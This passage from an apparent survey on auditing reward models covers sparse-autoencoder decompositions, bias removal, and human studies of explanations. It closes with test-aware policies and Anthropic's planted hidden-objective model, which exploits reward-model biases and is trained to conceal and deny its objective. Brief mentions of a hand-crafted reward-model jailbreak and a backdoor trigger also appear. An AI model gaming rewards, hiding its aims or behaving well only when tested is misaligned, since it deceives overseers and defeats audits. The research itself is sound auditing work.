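score ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant.

Each w · d is a fixed number of points per unit of activation. Suppose hidden states have three numbers, w is (0.5, 1, −1), and the constants are zero. The dictionary has the direction (2, 1, 0) for quotations, (0, 1, 0.5) for correct figures and (0, 0, 1) for apologies. A quotation is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 points per unit. A response with the hidden state (2.2, 4.2, 1.9) scores 3.4, which splits up as follows:

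| Latent feature | Activation | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Correct figures | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Apology | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Not reconstructed | | | 0.3 |

The points per unit are the same for every text, so an auditor can sort the whole dictionary by them and look for worrying entries that no response in the audit has activated. This is the main advantage over methods that work from behavior.

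However, the autoencoder also learns its dictionary from texts, so a feature that never occurred in those texts will probably have no entry. The fault could also lie in the part of the score that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by adding a loss term, λ(w · h − w · ĥ)², which penalizes reconstruction errors that change the score. The sum is valid only at the last layer, because later layers combine and transform the features of earlier ones, so an early feature has no fixed value in points.

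### From reading reward models to rebuilding them

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*, tried sparse autoencoders on very small models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. They looked for the latent features that most raised or lowered its score, then used these features to write by hand a "jailbreak" completion that earned a high reward. Their success is good evidence that they had understood something about the model.

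A reader of the post objected in the discussion that the features looked very superficial. One of them penalized web addresses, which seems a poor way for a reward model to score text. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reward model was that crude or the autoencoder had picked up only its cruder features.

The same discussion included a proposal to use the autoencoder's latent features to check whether an edit made for a contrast pair has added or removed other features that affect the reward. With a latent feature for typos, for example, an auditor could have caught the film review in which GPT-4o corrected the spelling as well as changing the opening vowel.

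Later work built the dictionary into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, which cuts a Llama 3 model off at half its depth, passes the final token's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the score directly from the latent features. The score is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions. The larger version's dictionary has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for any response.

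GPT-4o labeled one entry, with a weight of +0.0008, as calculations and programming, and another, with a weight of −0.0009, as harmful actions and advice. The researchers found a safety-related feature using a method from *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares activations between chosen and rejected responses in safety data. When they multiplied that feature's weight by a constant, scores rose for the good responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 and hardly changed for everything else.

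SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model with almost twice as many parameters. So a readable last step didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison, although the benchmark's leader now scores more than ten points higher than SARM. With random numbers in place of the trained dictionary, SARM scored 68.4.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from an ordinary language model and a ready-made dictionary of latent features. They picked the 128 features that were active more often for preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often for rejected ones. They then measured how far each hidden state pointed in those 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. With about 1,000 labeled examples and less than 1 percent of the usual trainable parameters, it matched or beat most of the reward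 models they tested it against. But because the small network has a hidden layer, its score is no longer a simple sum of contributions from each feature.

Both designs replace the reward model. A developer could adopt one to make future audits easier, but an auditor judging an existing reward model can't learn what it rewards by examining a different one.

### Switching latent features off

An auditor can disable a latent feature in an existing reward model and score the same texts again. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did this for formatting in six reward models built on Llama 3.1. They had a language model write 500 responses with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, and then remove the markup without changing the words. From the first ten layers, they chose the ten latent features whose activation rose most strongly and consistently with the markup. They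 set these features to zero, rebuilt the hidden states from the remaining ones, and let the reward model finish scoring.

They measured the effect on RM-Bench, where right and wrong answers come in different styles. When only the wrong answer had elaborate formatting, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points. When only the right answer had it, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, and when the formatting was equal, it fell by 1 point. We would expect this pattern if the ten features represented formatting and little else. However, the gap between the easy and hard comparisons only shrank from about 42 points to 30, so much of the models' dependence on style must come from something other than these features.

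Features that represent the same thing in two models can affect the models by different amounts. The researchers took ten features they had found in a Skywork model and disabled them in another model, Tulu. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons, where formatting favored the wrong answer, rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent, but its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent. Tulu now did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so the edit had apparently given it a slight preference for plain text.

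Rebuilding a hidden state changes the score even when no feature is disabled. In the ten layers that Sun and colleagues used, the change was typically 0.65 to 1.14 points, and reconstruction was much worse in later layers. Their dictionary came from the base language model, and training that model as a reward model had probably changed the later layers most. To isolate the effect of one feature, an auditor should therefore compare the score after editing it with the score after reconstruction alone, not with the original score.

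*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used latent features to detect and repair reversed preferences. The researchers changed pairs of responses in ways that shouldn't affect which is better. In some pairs, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most influenced the score until the preference flipped. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They then used a small classifier to tell the changed pairs from the originals. For the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2, the classifier identified paraphrased pairs with 94.6 percent accuracy from latent features but only 50.9 percent from raw hidden states, about as good as guessing.

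The hidden states must contain the information, since the autoencoder computes its features from them. But the researchers averaged over all the tokens in a response before classifying it. A few odd tokens can have little effect on an average of raw hidden-state values and still activate a latent feature that is otherwise inactive. The autoencoder was also trained on the dataset used for this test. On a different dataset, about truthfulness, the features' advantage was smaller (85.3 percent against 68.1).

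Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the changes. Suppressing the features that reacted most to the trigger restored the right choice in 95 percent of the backdoor cases. For paraphrases, the same approach restored only 30 percent of the leading Skywork model's choices, and it cut a smaller Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. A learned correction, which adds points to the score based on all the latent features, worked better on added warnings and did little damage elsewhere, but it restored the right choice in only 21 percent of the same backdoor cases.

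The researchers found the features behind the backdoor by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which required already knowing the trigger. The trigger evidently affects a small set of features, but an auditor who didn't know about it would have to notice them among thousands of others.

### Removing a direction from the score

A probe looks for one property instead of decomposing everything. To build one for length, Fein and colleagues collected hidden states from the last layer for long and short correct answers to the same math questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

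h′ = h − (p · h)p.

When the last step is linear, this has the same effect as leaving the hidden state unchanged and changing the weights from w to w − (w · p)p. In the worked example, removing the apology direction (0, 0, 1) changes w from (0.5, 1, −1) to (0.5, 1, 0), so apologies no longer lower the score, as intended. But removing one dependence can alter others. The direction for correct figures, (0, 1, 0.5), is partly aligned with the apology direction, so each unit of correct figures now adds 1 point instead of 0.5.

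Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent. They sorted the biases by whether removing a direction helped:

| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them | Smaller in both cases |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer began with a hedge | Smaller in all five |
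| Position | Results varied by 2 to 28 percent with an answer's place among the options | Smaller in three |
| Agreement with the user | They sided with a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases, on questions they could otherwise get right | Useful agreement suffered too |
| Style of particular language models | Scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of some model | Too entangled with content, in the researchers' view |

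The length result suggests that attempts to fix a bias in a reward model can overcorrect. Developers had trained the newer models not to favor long answers, and some of these models preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

When the researchers removed the directions for length, position and uncertainty together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But the right strength for an edit varied between models. In a related test, they measured how well a reward model's preference for statements of high or low confidence matched whether the answer was correct. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removal at half strength did no harm to the second model.

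Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change the final weights by the same formula but choose the direction and strength differently. They train a modified sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, and reserve one entry in its dictionary for each attribute on a list that includes length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They use measured differences between responses and controlled rewrites to tie each entry to its attribute. The reserved entries had an average correlation of 0.55 with their attributes, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching entries in an ordinary dictionary.

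Even an entry that detects an attribute may not show how to repair the reward model. Editing the weights along the entries' own directions, the d's in the sum above, raised accuracy by only about half a point on each of three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points by instead using the direction in which hidden states tend to move when the entry is active. That direction includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute, which may be why it works better, but editing along it may also remove more than the attribute. The result suggests that a latent feature's contribution in an additive breakdown can greatly understate how much the score depends on what the feature detects.

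Combining several edits raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Two of the benchmarks consist of comparisons in which style favors the wrong response, so a model that overcorrected slightly would also do well on them. The effect on trained policies is more convincing. A policy trained with the edited reward model wrote answers averaging 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated them 4.53 out of 10 for quality instead of 4.29. For a second policy, quality stayed the same while wordiness and sycophancy fell.

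### Whether an auditor needs a dictionary

Sun and colleagues conclude that removing a bias effectively requires sparse decomposition. They also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states at every layer they edited, without using a dictionary, and accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent, where 50 is chance. But this procedure subtracts the same amount from texts that have no formatting, which may produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training. Fein and colleagues edited the last layer, removing only the part of each hidden state that lay along the unwanted direction, and lost less than a point of accuracy. A probe is probably enough for a property that the auditor can already name and illustrate, but a dictionary can also produce candidate features that nobody has named.

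The auditor could also read single neurons, the units inside each layer whose outputs add up to the hidden state. Each neuron adds a fixed direction multiplied by its activation, so its direct contribution to the score is a product like those in the table, apart from a rescaling step near the end. There would be no reconstruction error, and the auditor wouldn't have to wonder whether a feature belonged to the reward model or only to the dictionary.

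None of these experiments tested that idea. Their comparisons of latent features with raw activity used hidden states, which mix the outputs of many neurons, so the poor results for raw activity aren't evidence against using individual neurons. Even if neurons in ordinary language models turn out to be mostly readable, researchers would still have to check that the neurons stay readable after the model is trained as a reward model. They would also have to label them, as they do latent features.

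### Dictionaries for the data and for the policy

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the human preference comparisons that reward models learn from. A separate network converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the autoencoder learns from the difference between the two lists in a pair. It learns only 32 features, few enough for a person to read them all, and about four are active in each pair. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

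The seven datasets they studied contain conflicting preferences. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest effect in that dataset. In a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory signals. Reversing the labels on the Arena comparisons that penalized refusals raised a reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37 percent without lowering its overall score.

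An auditor can use these descriptions as a list of features to test. For example, Markdown raised the win rate on Arena by 19 points, which is a reason to test how formatting affects the scores of any reward model trained on that data. The list is probably incomplete, because on average the features achieved only 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices.

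Beigi and colleagues start at the other end, with a policy whose reward model is unavailable. They show a new network one response from the trained policy and four from its starting model, and train it to give the trained policy's response the highest score. If R is the new network's score, the probability it assigns to response i is

e^(R_i) / (e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_5)).

The network gives higher scores to whatever makes the trained policy's responses recognizable, so it learns a reward that would explain how training changed the policy. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the original on 84 to 88 percent of comparisons. GPT-4 rated a policy trained on the reconstruction about as good as the original policy, preferring the new one 46 to 49 percent of the time.

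They then break the reconstructed score into latent features and flag those whose contribution to known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a policy that exploited a preference for length, they flagged 22 features, which concerned wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. In an overly cautious policy, penalizing the flagged features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent.

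The reconstruction covers only what the policy learned to pursue, so it misses any flaw in the reward model that the policy never exploited. It also needs 100 to 500 examples of hacking, which the researchers acknowledge limits its use against unanticipated kinds of hacking.

### Where the labels come from

The autoencoder supplies only activations and directions, so somebody has to work out what each latent feature represents. The usual method is to collect the texts that activate the feature most and have a language model summarize what they have in common. Beigi and colleagues used the top 100 passages for each feature, and Movva and colleagues used five pairs with high activations. An overseer who reads the resulting label relies on a few chosen examples and a description of them, and both can mislead in the same ways as examples and descriptions of the reward model itself. This method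 also requires choosing examples to explain thousands of features instead of one score.

GPT-4o-mini mislabeled a feature that Sun and colleagues disabled. It described the feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the texts that activated it most, including an advertisement for a house and an article about two employees, shared the pair of asterisks that marks bold type in Markdown. An overseer who saw only the label might think it reasonable for a reward model to favor this feature.

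Some of SARM's labels are doubtful in the same way. GPT-4o labeled a feature that raises the score "ethical considerations", but one of the texts listed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature partly detects polite closing lines, its weight partly rewards a stock phrase rather than ethics, much like the other reward model's preference for "Hope this helps!" The texts for the feature labeled derogatory and offensive include a mild joke about sausages and advice on using aliases.

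The source of the texts matters too. Beigi and colleagues took theirs only from examples of reward hacking, so even a feature with a good general use would appear only in those examples.

Movva and colleagues check each label on new examples. A language model uses the label to pick which of two responses has more of the feature, and the researchers keep the label if these picks correlate significantly with the activations. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.2 would be enough to pass, so the check removes labels that are outright wrong but can keep rather poor ones. The researchers treat labels as a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of activations, not just the highest.

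An accurate description of the top texts can still name the wrong property. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for these texts, and a small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups cleanly. These features could easily be mistaken for signs of good reasoning.

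But a simple classifier based on word and phrase counts could also separate the groups. On new examples, it ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 75 percent of the time. A classifier that used only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed final answer did so about 70 percent of the time, though with a wide margin of error. Of the high-reward solutions, 99 percent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. An existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that separated the groups. The hidden states came from an ordinary language model, not a reward model, but auditors of reward models could make the same mistake if they label features by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring texts.

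Interventions provide stronger evidence than labels. If disabling a feature changes the scores more than a plain reconstruction does, the score depends on whatever the feature detects. But the intervention doesn't show what the feature detects. Disabling the feature for bold type would have changed the scores whether or not the overseer accepted GPT-4o-mini's label.

An auditor can settle what a feature means by editing responses, as with other descriptions. If the label is right, adding the named property to a response should activate the feature and move the score, while adding a rival property, such as bold type without any key attributes, should do neither. The auditor would run this test on the few features with large contributions and suspicious labels, because a single response in SARM can have 192 active features, far more than an overseer could check by hand.

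## Whether people learn more from examples or from descriptions

After an auditor finds a preference and confirms it by editing responses, they still have to explain it to the overseer. They could show chosen examples, as the robot method would, or describe the preference in words with a rubric or a label. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on people, but mostly with robots and simulated grids, and the results depend a good deal on how understanding is defined.

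### Ways to measure what a person has understood

Huang and colleagues asked people who had watched the car to predict which path it would take next. Overseers could be tested in a similar way, by asking them to predict which of two new responses a reward model will score higher. Overseers may also need to find a fault in the reward model or help correct it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people who can see the gaps in what a robot has learned will teach it more efficiently.

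Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches a robot's. An experiment with people showed that the measures fall into two groups, one concerning the features and their weights and the other concerning the behavior that follows from them. A person might do well on one group and badly on the other.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. For the first, people rank the features by importance. Each ranking amounts to a set of orderings, such as "quotations matter more than accuracy", and the score is

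feature ranking = (orderings found in both the person's ranking and the true one) / (orderings found in either).

If a reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1, quotations 2 and length 0, an overseer who ranks accuracy above quotations, and both above length, has two of the three orderings right. The two rankings contain four different orderings between them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. With ten features, the same single mistake would give 44/46, or 0.96. An overseer could therefore score almost perfectly without knowing that the reward model weights quotations above accuracy, the one fact that makes it unfit for use. The score also ignores the size of the weights, since the ranking would be the same if a quotation were worth 50 points instead of 2.

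For the second measure, people produce the behavior that they think will earn the most reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

Suppose an overseer has to pick the highest-scoring of three responses. The first has an accuracy of 1 and a quotation, and scores 3. The second has an accuracy of 2 and no quotation, and scores 2. The third has an accuracy of 0 and no quotation, and scores 0. An overseer who doesn't know about the bonus for quotations picks the second response because it is the most accurate, and still gets 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

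Prediction tests can flatter people in the same way, as they can a simulator, if the better response wins in most of the pairs.

Most of these studies also measure workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of six questions about how demanding a task was. Low workload is desirable, but a misleading explanation can also be very easy to read.

### More detail costs more effort

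*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways to explain a reward function. As the number of features grew, people understood less and worked harder. Giving them the reward information directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but complete or nearly complete information raised their workload. Abstraction, which groups related features, was the next best approach and also came with a lower workload in the more complex settings.

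Sanneman, Tucker and Shah then tried to put numbers on this trade-off. In one of their experiments, people planned a path through a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Instead of the individual rewards, they saw a heat map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions. The researchers measured two properties of each map:

- Complexity is how much a square's region reveals about which square it is. It is 0 bits for a single region and at most 3 bits for eight.
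- Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its region as well as the map allows.

An efficient map has little distortion for its complexity. To vary distortion and complexity separately, the researchers also drew maps whose regions depended on something irrelevant to the reward, such as a square's column. These maps could be as complex as the efficient ones but still reveal little about the reward.

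A second experiment replaced the squares with colors, whose reward depended on how much blue they contained. The researchers kept 45 people in each experiment and found these rank correlations:

| Reward function | Feature ranking with distortion | Best demonstration with distortion | Workload with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
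| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colors, continuous | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers pooled the data within each experiment, the link between complexity and workload was significant in both. The analysis included the irrelevant maps, so extra detail seems to take readers effort to process whether or not it is useful.

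Demonstrations with colors may have had weak results because the task took more steps and because some people found the best path by luck. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares that people had to cross. In the color experiment, they had to look up each color on a separate chart and then plan a path. An overseer who reads a rubric has even more to work out, because they have to turn "less weight on reliability" into a prediction about two particular web pages.

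Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that they made their maps from the true reward function, and that maps made without it would be more distorted. An auditor can use a reward model to score any given text but can't score every possible text, so any summary of the model has to be based on a sample.

### Naming a feature or showing the behavior

One experiment compared words with a demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people. Its existing training data left one of these four objectives unclear, and the new demonstrations were meant to clarify it.

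Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the motion it currently rated best. In the third, it named the objective it was uncertain about, and the researchers ensured that it always named the right one. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks per condition, for a total of 216 demonstrations across all participants.

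People who had watched the robot's motion often misidentified the problem, even though they had just heard the list of four objectives. People who had heard the robot name the objective mostly reported concentrating on the right one. The researchers retrained the robot on each person's demonstrations and measured the change in its reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the objective, but fell by 0.016 when it had shown its motion and by 0.018 when it had given no guidance.

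The gain depended on both the people and the learning algorithm. When the robot had named an objective, the algorithm gave that objective more weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this adjustment, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When all the conditions used the adjustment, they no longer differed significantly. So the experiment is better evidence about what people notice than about how well they teach.

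It is also weak evidence against chosen examples, because the robot's motion wasn't chosen to reveal anything. People saw a single attempt and had to guess what was wrong with it. Showing them two motions that differed only in their distance from the laptop might have made the problem obvious.

People also interpreted verbal guidance differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. The spread in people's average distances was more than twice as large as without guidance (0.137 against 0.062). Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behavior as well as naming the feature.

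People also became less consistent about the objectives that the robot hadn't named. When it asked about distance from people, the spread in distance from the laptop more than tripled. The instructions told them to focus on what the robot didn't understand, but an auditor should still expect a similar effect, because an overseer who has just read about one bias may look less carefully for others.

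Naming the objective didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the named objective, five preferred seeing the motion, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the motion said it gave them something concrete to repair.

### Written summaries and selected clips

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared written summaries of a policy with video clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that picks the moments when an agent's choice of action matters most. Three agents had to unlock a door in a small grid. One could see everything in front of it and took efficient routes, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each agent's behavior from captions of 50 episodes. The video summaries showed 20 moments from 300 episodes.

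The researchers kept 192 of their 200 participants. Each person watched two minutes of an agent's behavior and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the written summaries higher on every question, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5 percent considered them better for understanding the agent.

The next task tested understanding. Each person saw either a written summary or a summary made of clips, and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, and the difference between the two was not significant for any of the three agents. The test probably favored the clips, because people who saw them only had to match one video with another. Still, people did not do measurably better with written summaries, despite strongly preferring them.

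For the short-sighted agent, people who read a summary were significantly more confident in their answers, but not significantly more accurate. Some of their comments suggest why an overseer should be careful with such summaries. One participant praised the written summary for describing information that "isn't visible in the video". Another thought it revealed the agent's code, such as a rule to turn right at walls. The agent was a trained network with no such code, and GPT-4 Turbo had only a record of its observations, actions and rewards to work from, so the explanations were guesses.

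Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries' claims, giving half credit for partial matches, and the average score was 0.82. They rejected, for example, the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls. A reader who has only the summary can't tell which claims to distrust, so a few clips would be useful as a check even if the reader learned nothing new from them.

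Two other studies compared forms of explanation more broadly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested several forms on 286 people, including natural language, similar past cases and counterfactuals. It reports benefits for counterfactuals in particular, which are the closest of the three to contrast pairs. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found less support for contrasts. Complete explanations of a policy did better than contrastive ones on at least one measure when they were no longer, but there was no significant difference when the contrastive explanations were much shorter. The amount people have to take in may matter as much as the form of the explanation.

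### When the reader is a language model

In October 2026, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one model can convey a criterion such as "joke ends with surprise" to another. The test has three steps:

1. A model reads the criterion and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. A receiver sees 30 of the labeled texts, but not the criterion, and writes a rule that would explain the labels.
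3. The first model applies that rule to other texts, and the researchers compare the results with its original labels.

They measure the match in bits. The result is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and 1 if they match perfectly on a criterion that applies to half the texts.

One experiment tested whether examples help by taking 449 criteria with written definitions and adding four real texts to each, two that met the criterion and two that didn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, which played both roles, the average rose from 0.043 to 0.050 bits. For a criterion that applies to half the texts, this is roughly the difference between 62 and 63 percent agreement. A model with 14 billion parameters gained 0.005 bits, and several smaller ones lost a little. Part of Llama 3.3 70B's gain came from criteria for which it had answered no to every text when given only the definition. There were 121 of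 these, and with examples it answered yes at least sometimes on 39 of them.

The examples in that test were random, so the researchers also tried choosing them. One method picked texts that the definition had failed to convey. Another picked nearly identical texts with opposite labels, much like contrast pairs. A third resembled the robot method but used a language model instead of the observer model. It built a set of six texts by repeatedly adding the one that most improved a simulated receiver's reconstruction. None of these methods reliably beat arbitrary examples. The sets that Llama 70B chose for itself did slightly better than random ones, but with only 48 criteria this could have been chance.

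The researchers suspected that the test put examples at a disadvantage, since the receiver had to turn what it learned into a rule. So they also let the receiver pass on its labeled texts instead. With Llama 70B, four texts that the receiver chose achieved 0.030 bits and all 30 texts achieved 0.036, compared with 0.043 for a written rule. The four chosen texts did no better than four random ones. With scrambled labels, the four texts still achieved 0.025 bits, so most of their effect didn't come from showing which texts met the criterion.

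If the overseer is a model like these, the auditor should put most of the effort into writing a clear criterion. A model that has only examples should probably turn them into a rule before using them. An auditor who uses a simulator to choose examples may also find that every set looks about equally good. But Llama 3.3 70B is well behind the best current models, and stronger ones may learn more from examples. Many of the criteria were also familiar qualities of writing, such as use of the active voice, that models have already learned by name. A reward model's preference for triple spaces is not a familiar quality of this kind, and an auditor often has no correct definition of such a preference to give the overseer.

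These results come from models, and people might learn more from examples. Spangher and colleagues identified 65 criteria that models failed to convey well and that larger models were not expected to convey much better. They found published figures on human agreement for 37 of these, and people agreed at least moderately on 28. Among 679 criteria that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, people agreed poorly on 53 percent. Agreement on labels doesn't directly measure learning from examples, but these figures are a good reason not to assume that what works for a model will work for a person.

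### From small worlds to pages of text

The experiments with people mostly avoid the hardest part of an audit, which is finding a feature that matters but that the overseer may never have thought of. The driving reward had five features, and participants in the mug experiment heard all four objectives before they began, so people only had to work out which of a few known things mattered.

Descriptions also had an advantage in the small worlds because the researchers could usually make sure they were true. The direct reward information that Sanneman and Shah gave people, for example, came from the reward function itself. A rubric for a text reward model only approximates the model. Even the best rubrics for ordinary users' preferences get about a quarter of comparisons wrong, and an overseer who learns a rubric perfectly will learn its mistakes too.

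On the other hand, examples take far longer to absorb when they are texts. A person can watch a car merge in a few seconds. At 240 words a minute, a pair of 300-word responses takes two and a half minutes to read, so an overseer can read eight pairs in 20 minutes. In a thesis, Lee (2024) points out that the usual calculation of how much a demonstration reveals ignores how hard the demonstration is for a person to learn from. For text, length adds to that difficulty. A 240-word rubric takes a minute to read, so adding one to the examples would take less than half as long as reading another pair.

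### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have compared these options for a text reward model. A direct comparison would divide overseers at random into five groups and give four of them 20 minutes each with different material:

- examples chosen with an observer model, with coverage of different kinds of response
- random examples
- a written description
- the same description with a few chosen examples

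The fifth group would see nothing. Everyone would then predict the reward model's choices on the same 40 unseen comparisons. About half of these should be ones that people usually get wrong without help, so that they can't score well on common sense alone.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 63 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. That is more than twice as many people per group as in the driving study, and 315 people in all, compared with 192 in the study of written summaries.

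The researchers should generate the description automatically and leave in its ordinary errors, since an overseer in a real audit would get those too. Examples would be worth including if they helped people notice these errors, even if they didn't improve the average prediction. The researchers should also record people's confidence in each answer, because a fluent description might raise confidence more than accuracy.

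With a second reward model that has a planted bias, the researchers could test whether people can find a fault in addition to predicting choices. They could also give a language model the same materials and questions. If the sets of examples that helped it most also helped people most, auditors would have some reason to trust a language model to simulate people when choosing examples.

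## Whether behavior alone can reveal an objective

Huang and colleagues could treat every merge as evidence about the car's objective because the car drove the same way whether or not anyone was watching. A trained policy, however, may misbehave only in situations that the auditor never tries, or behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a policy has an unwanted objective, then sees it behave well in ten situations chosen to bring that objective out. If a policy with the objective would misbehave in half of such situations, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 0.01 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance of recognizing each test and behaving well, and misbehaved in half of the tests it didn't recognize, the probability would fall only to about 6 percent. If it recognized every test, the probability would stay at 10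 percent no matter how many examples the auditor saw, because a policy without the objective would behave the same way.

A policy can also show its odd habits while hiding the reason for them. An auditor who has seen ten of the habits may then be unable to predict the eleventh. Anthropic built a model like this to test whether auditors could work out its objective.

### A model trained to please reward models

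Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers planted the objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even in an omelette recipe. They then trained the model on generated documents, including fake blog posts and academic papers, that presented these biases as facts about the reward models used in RLHF. Training on the documents alone didn't make the model exploit the biases, so the researchers trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting 47 of them.

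The model also exploited the other five biases and new ones that it learned about only during testing. Nothing connects the 52 behaviors except the claim that reward models favor them. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

At first the model readily admitted this when asked. The researchers trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions. It still put chocolate in sushi recipes, but said the chocolate added depth of flavor.

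An overseer could have learned from well-chosen examples that this model favors chocolate in recipes. The examples would have revealed little about the other 51 behaviors, because an overseer who had never heard of the invented biases would probably not have listed the true objective as a candidate.

### The blind auditing game

The researchers who trained the model gave it to four teams that knew nothing about its training. Three of the teams could also examine a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its root cause and list all the model's other behaviors with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

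All three winning teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases there or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject. On the best team, one researcher found the documents after 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, then looked through the latent features it activated until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases.

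The team without access to the data failed. A single failure can't show whether the missing data or the team's skill caused it, and one reader of the post doubted that the team was as good as professional jailbreakers. The model's behavior contained clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when auditors began its answer with what looked like private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mentioning reward models.

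Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also notes that a real flaw may not come with a small set of documents that fully explains it. This is probably the most serious limit on the result, because finding those documents decided the game.

### What the individual techniques contributed

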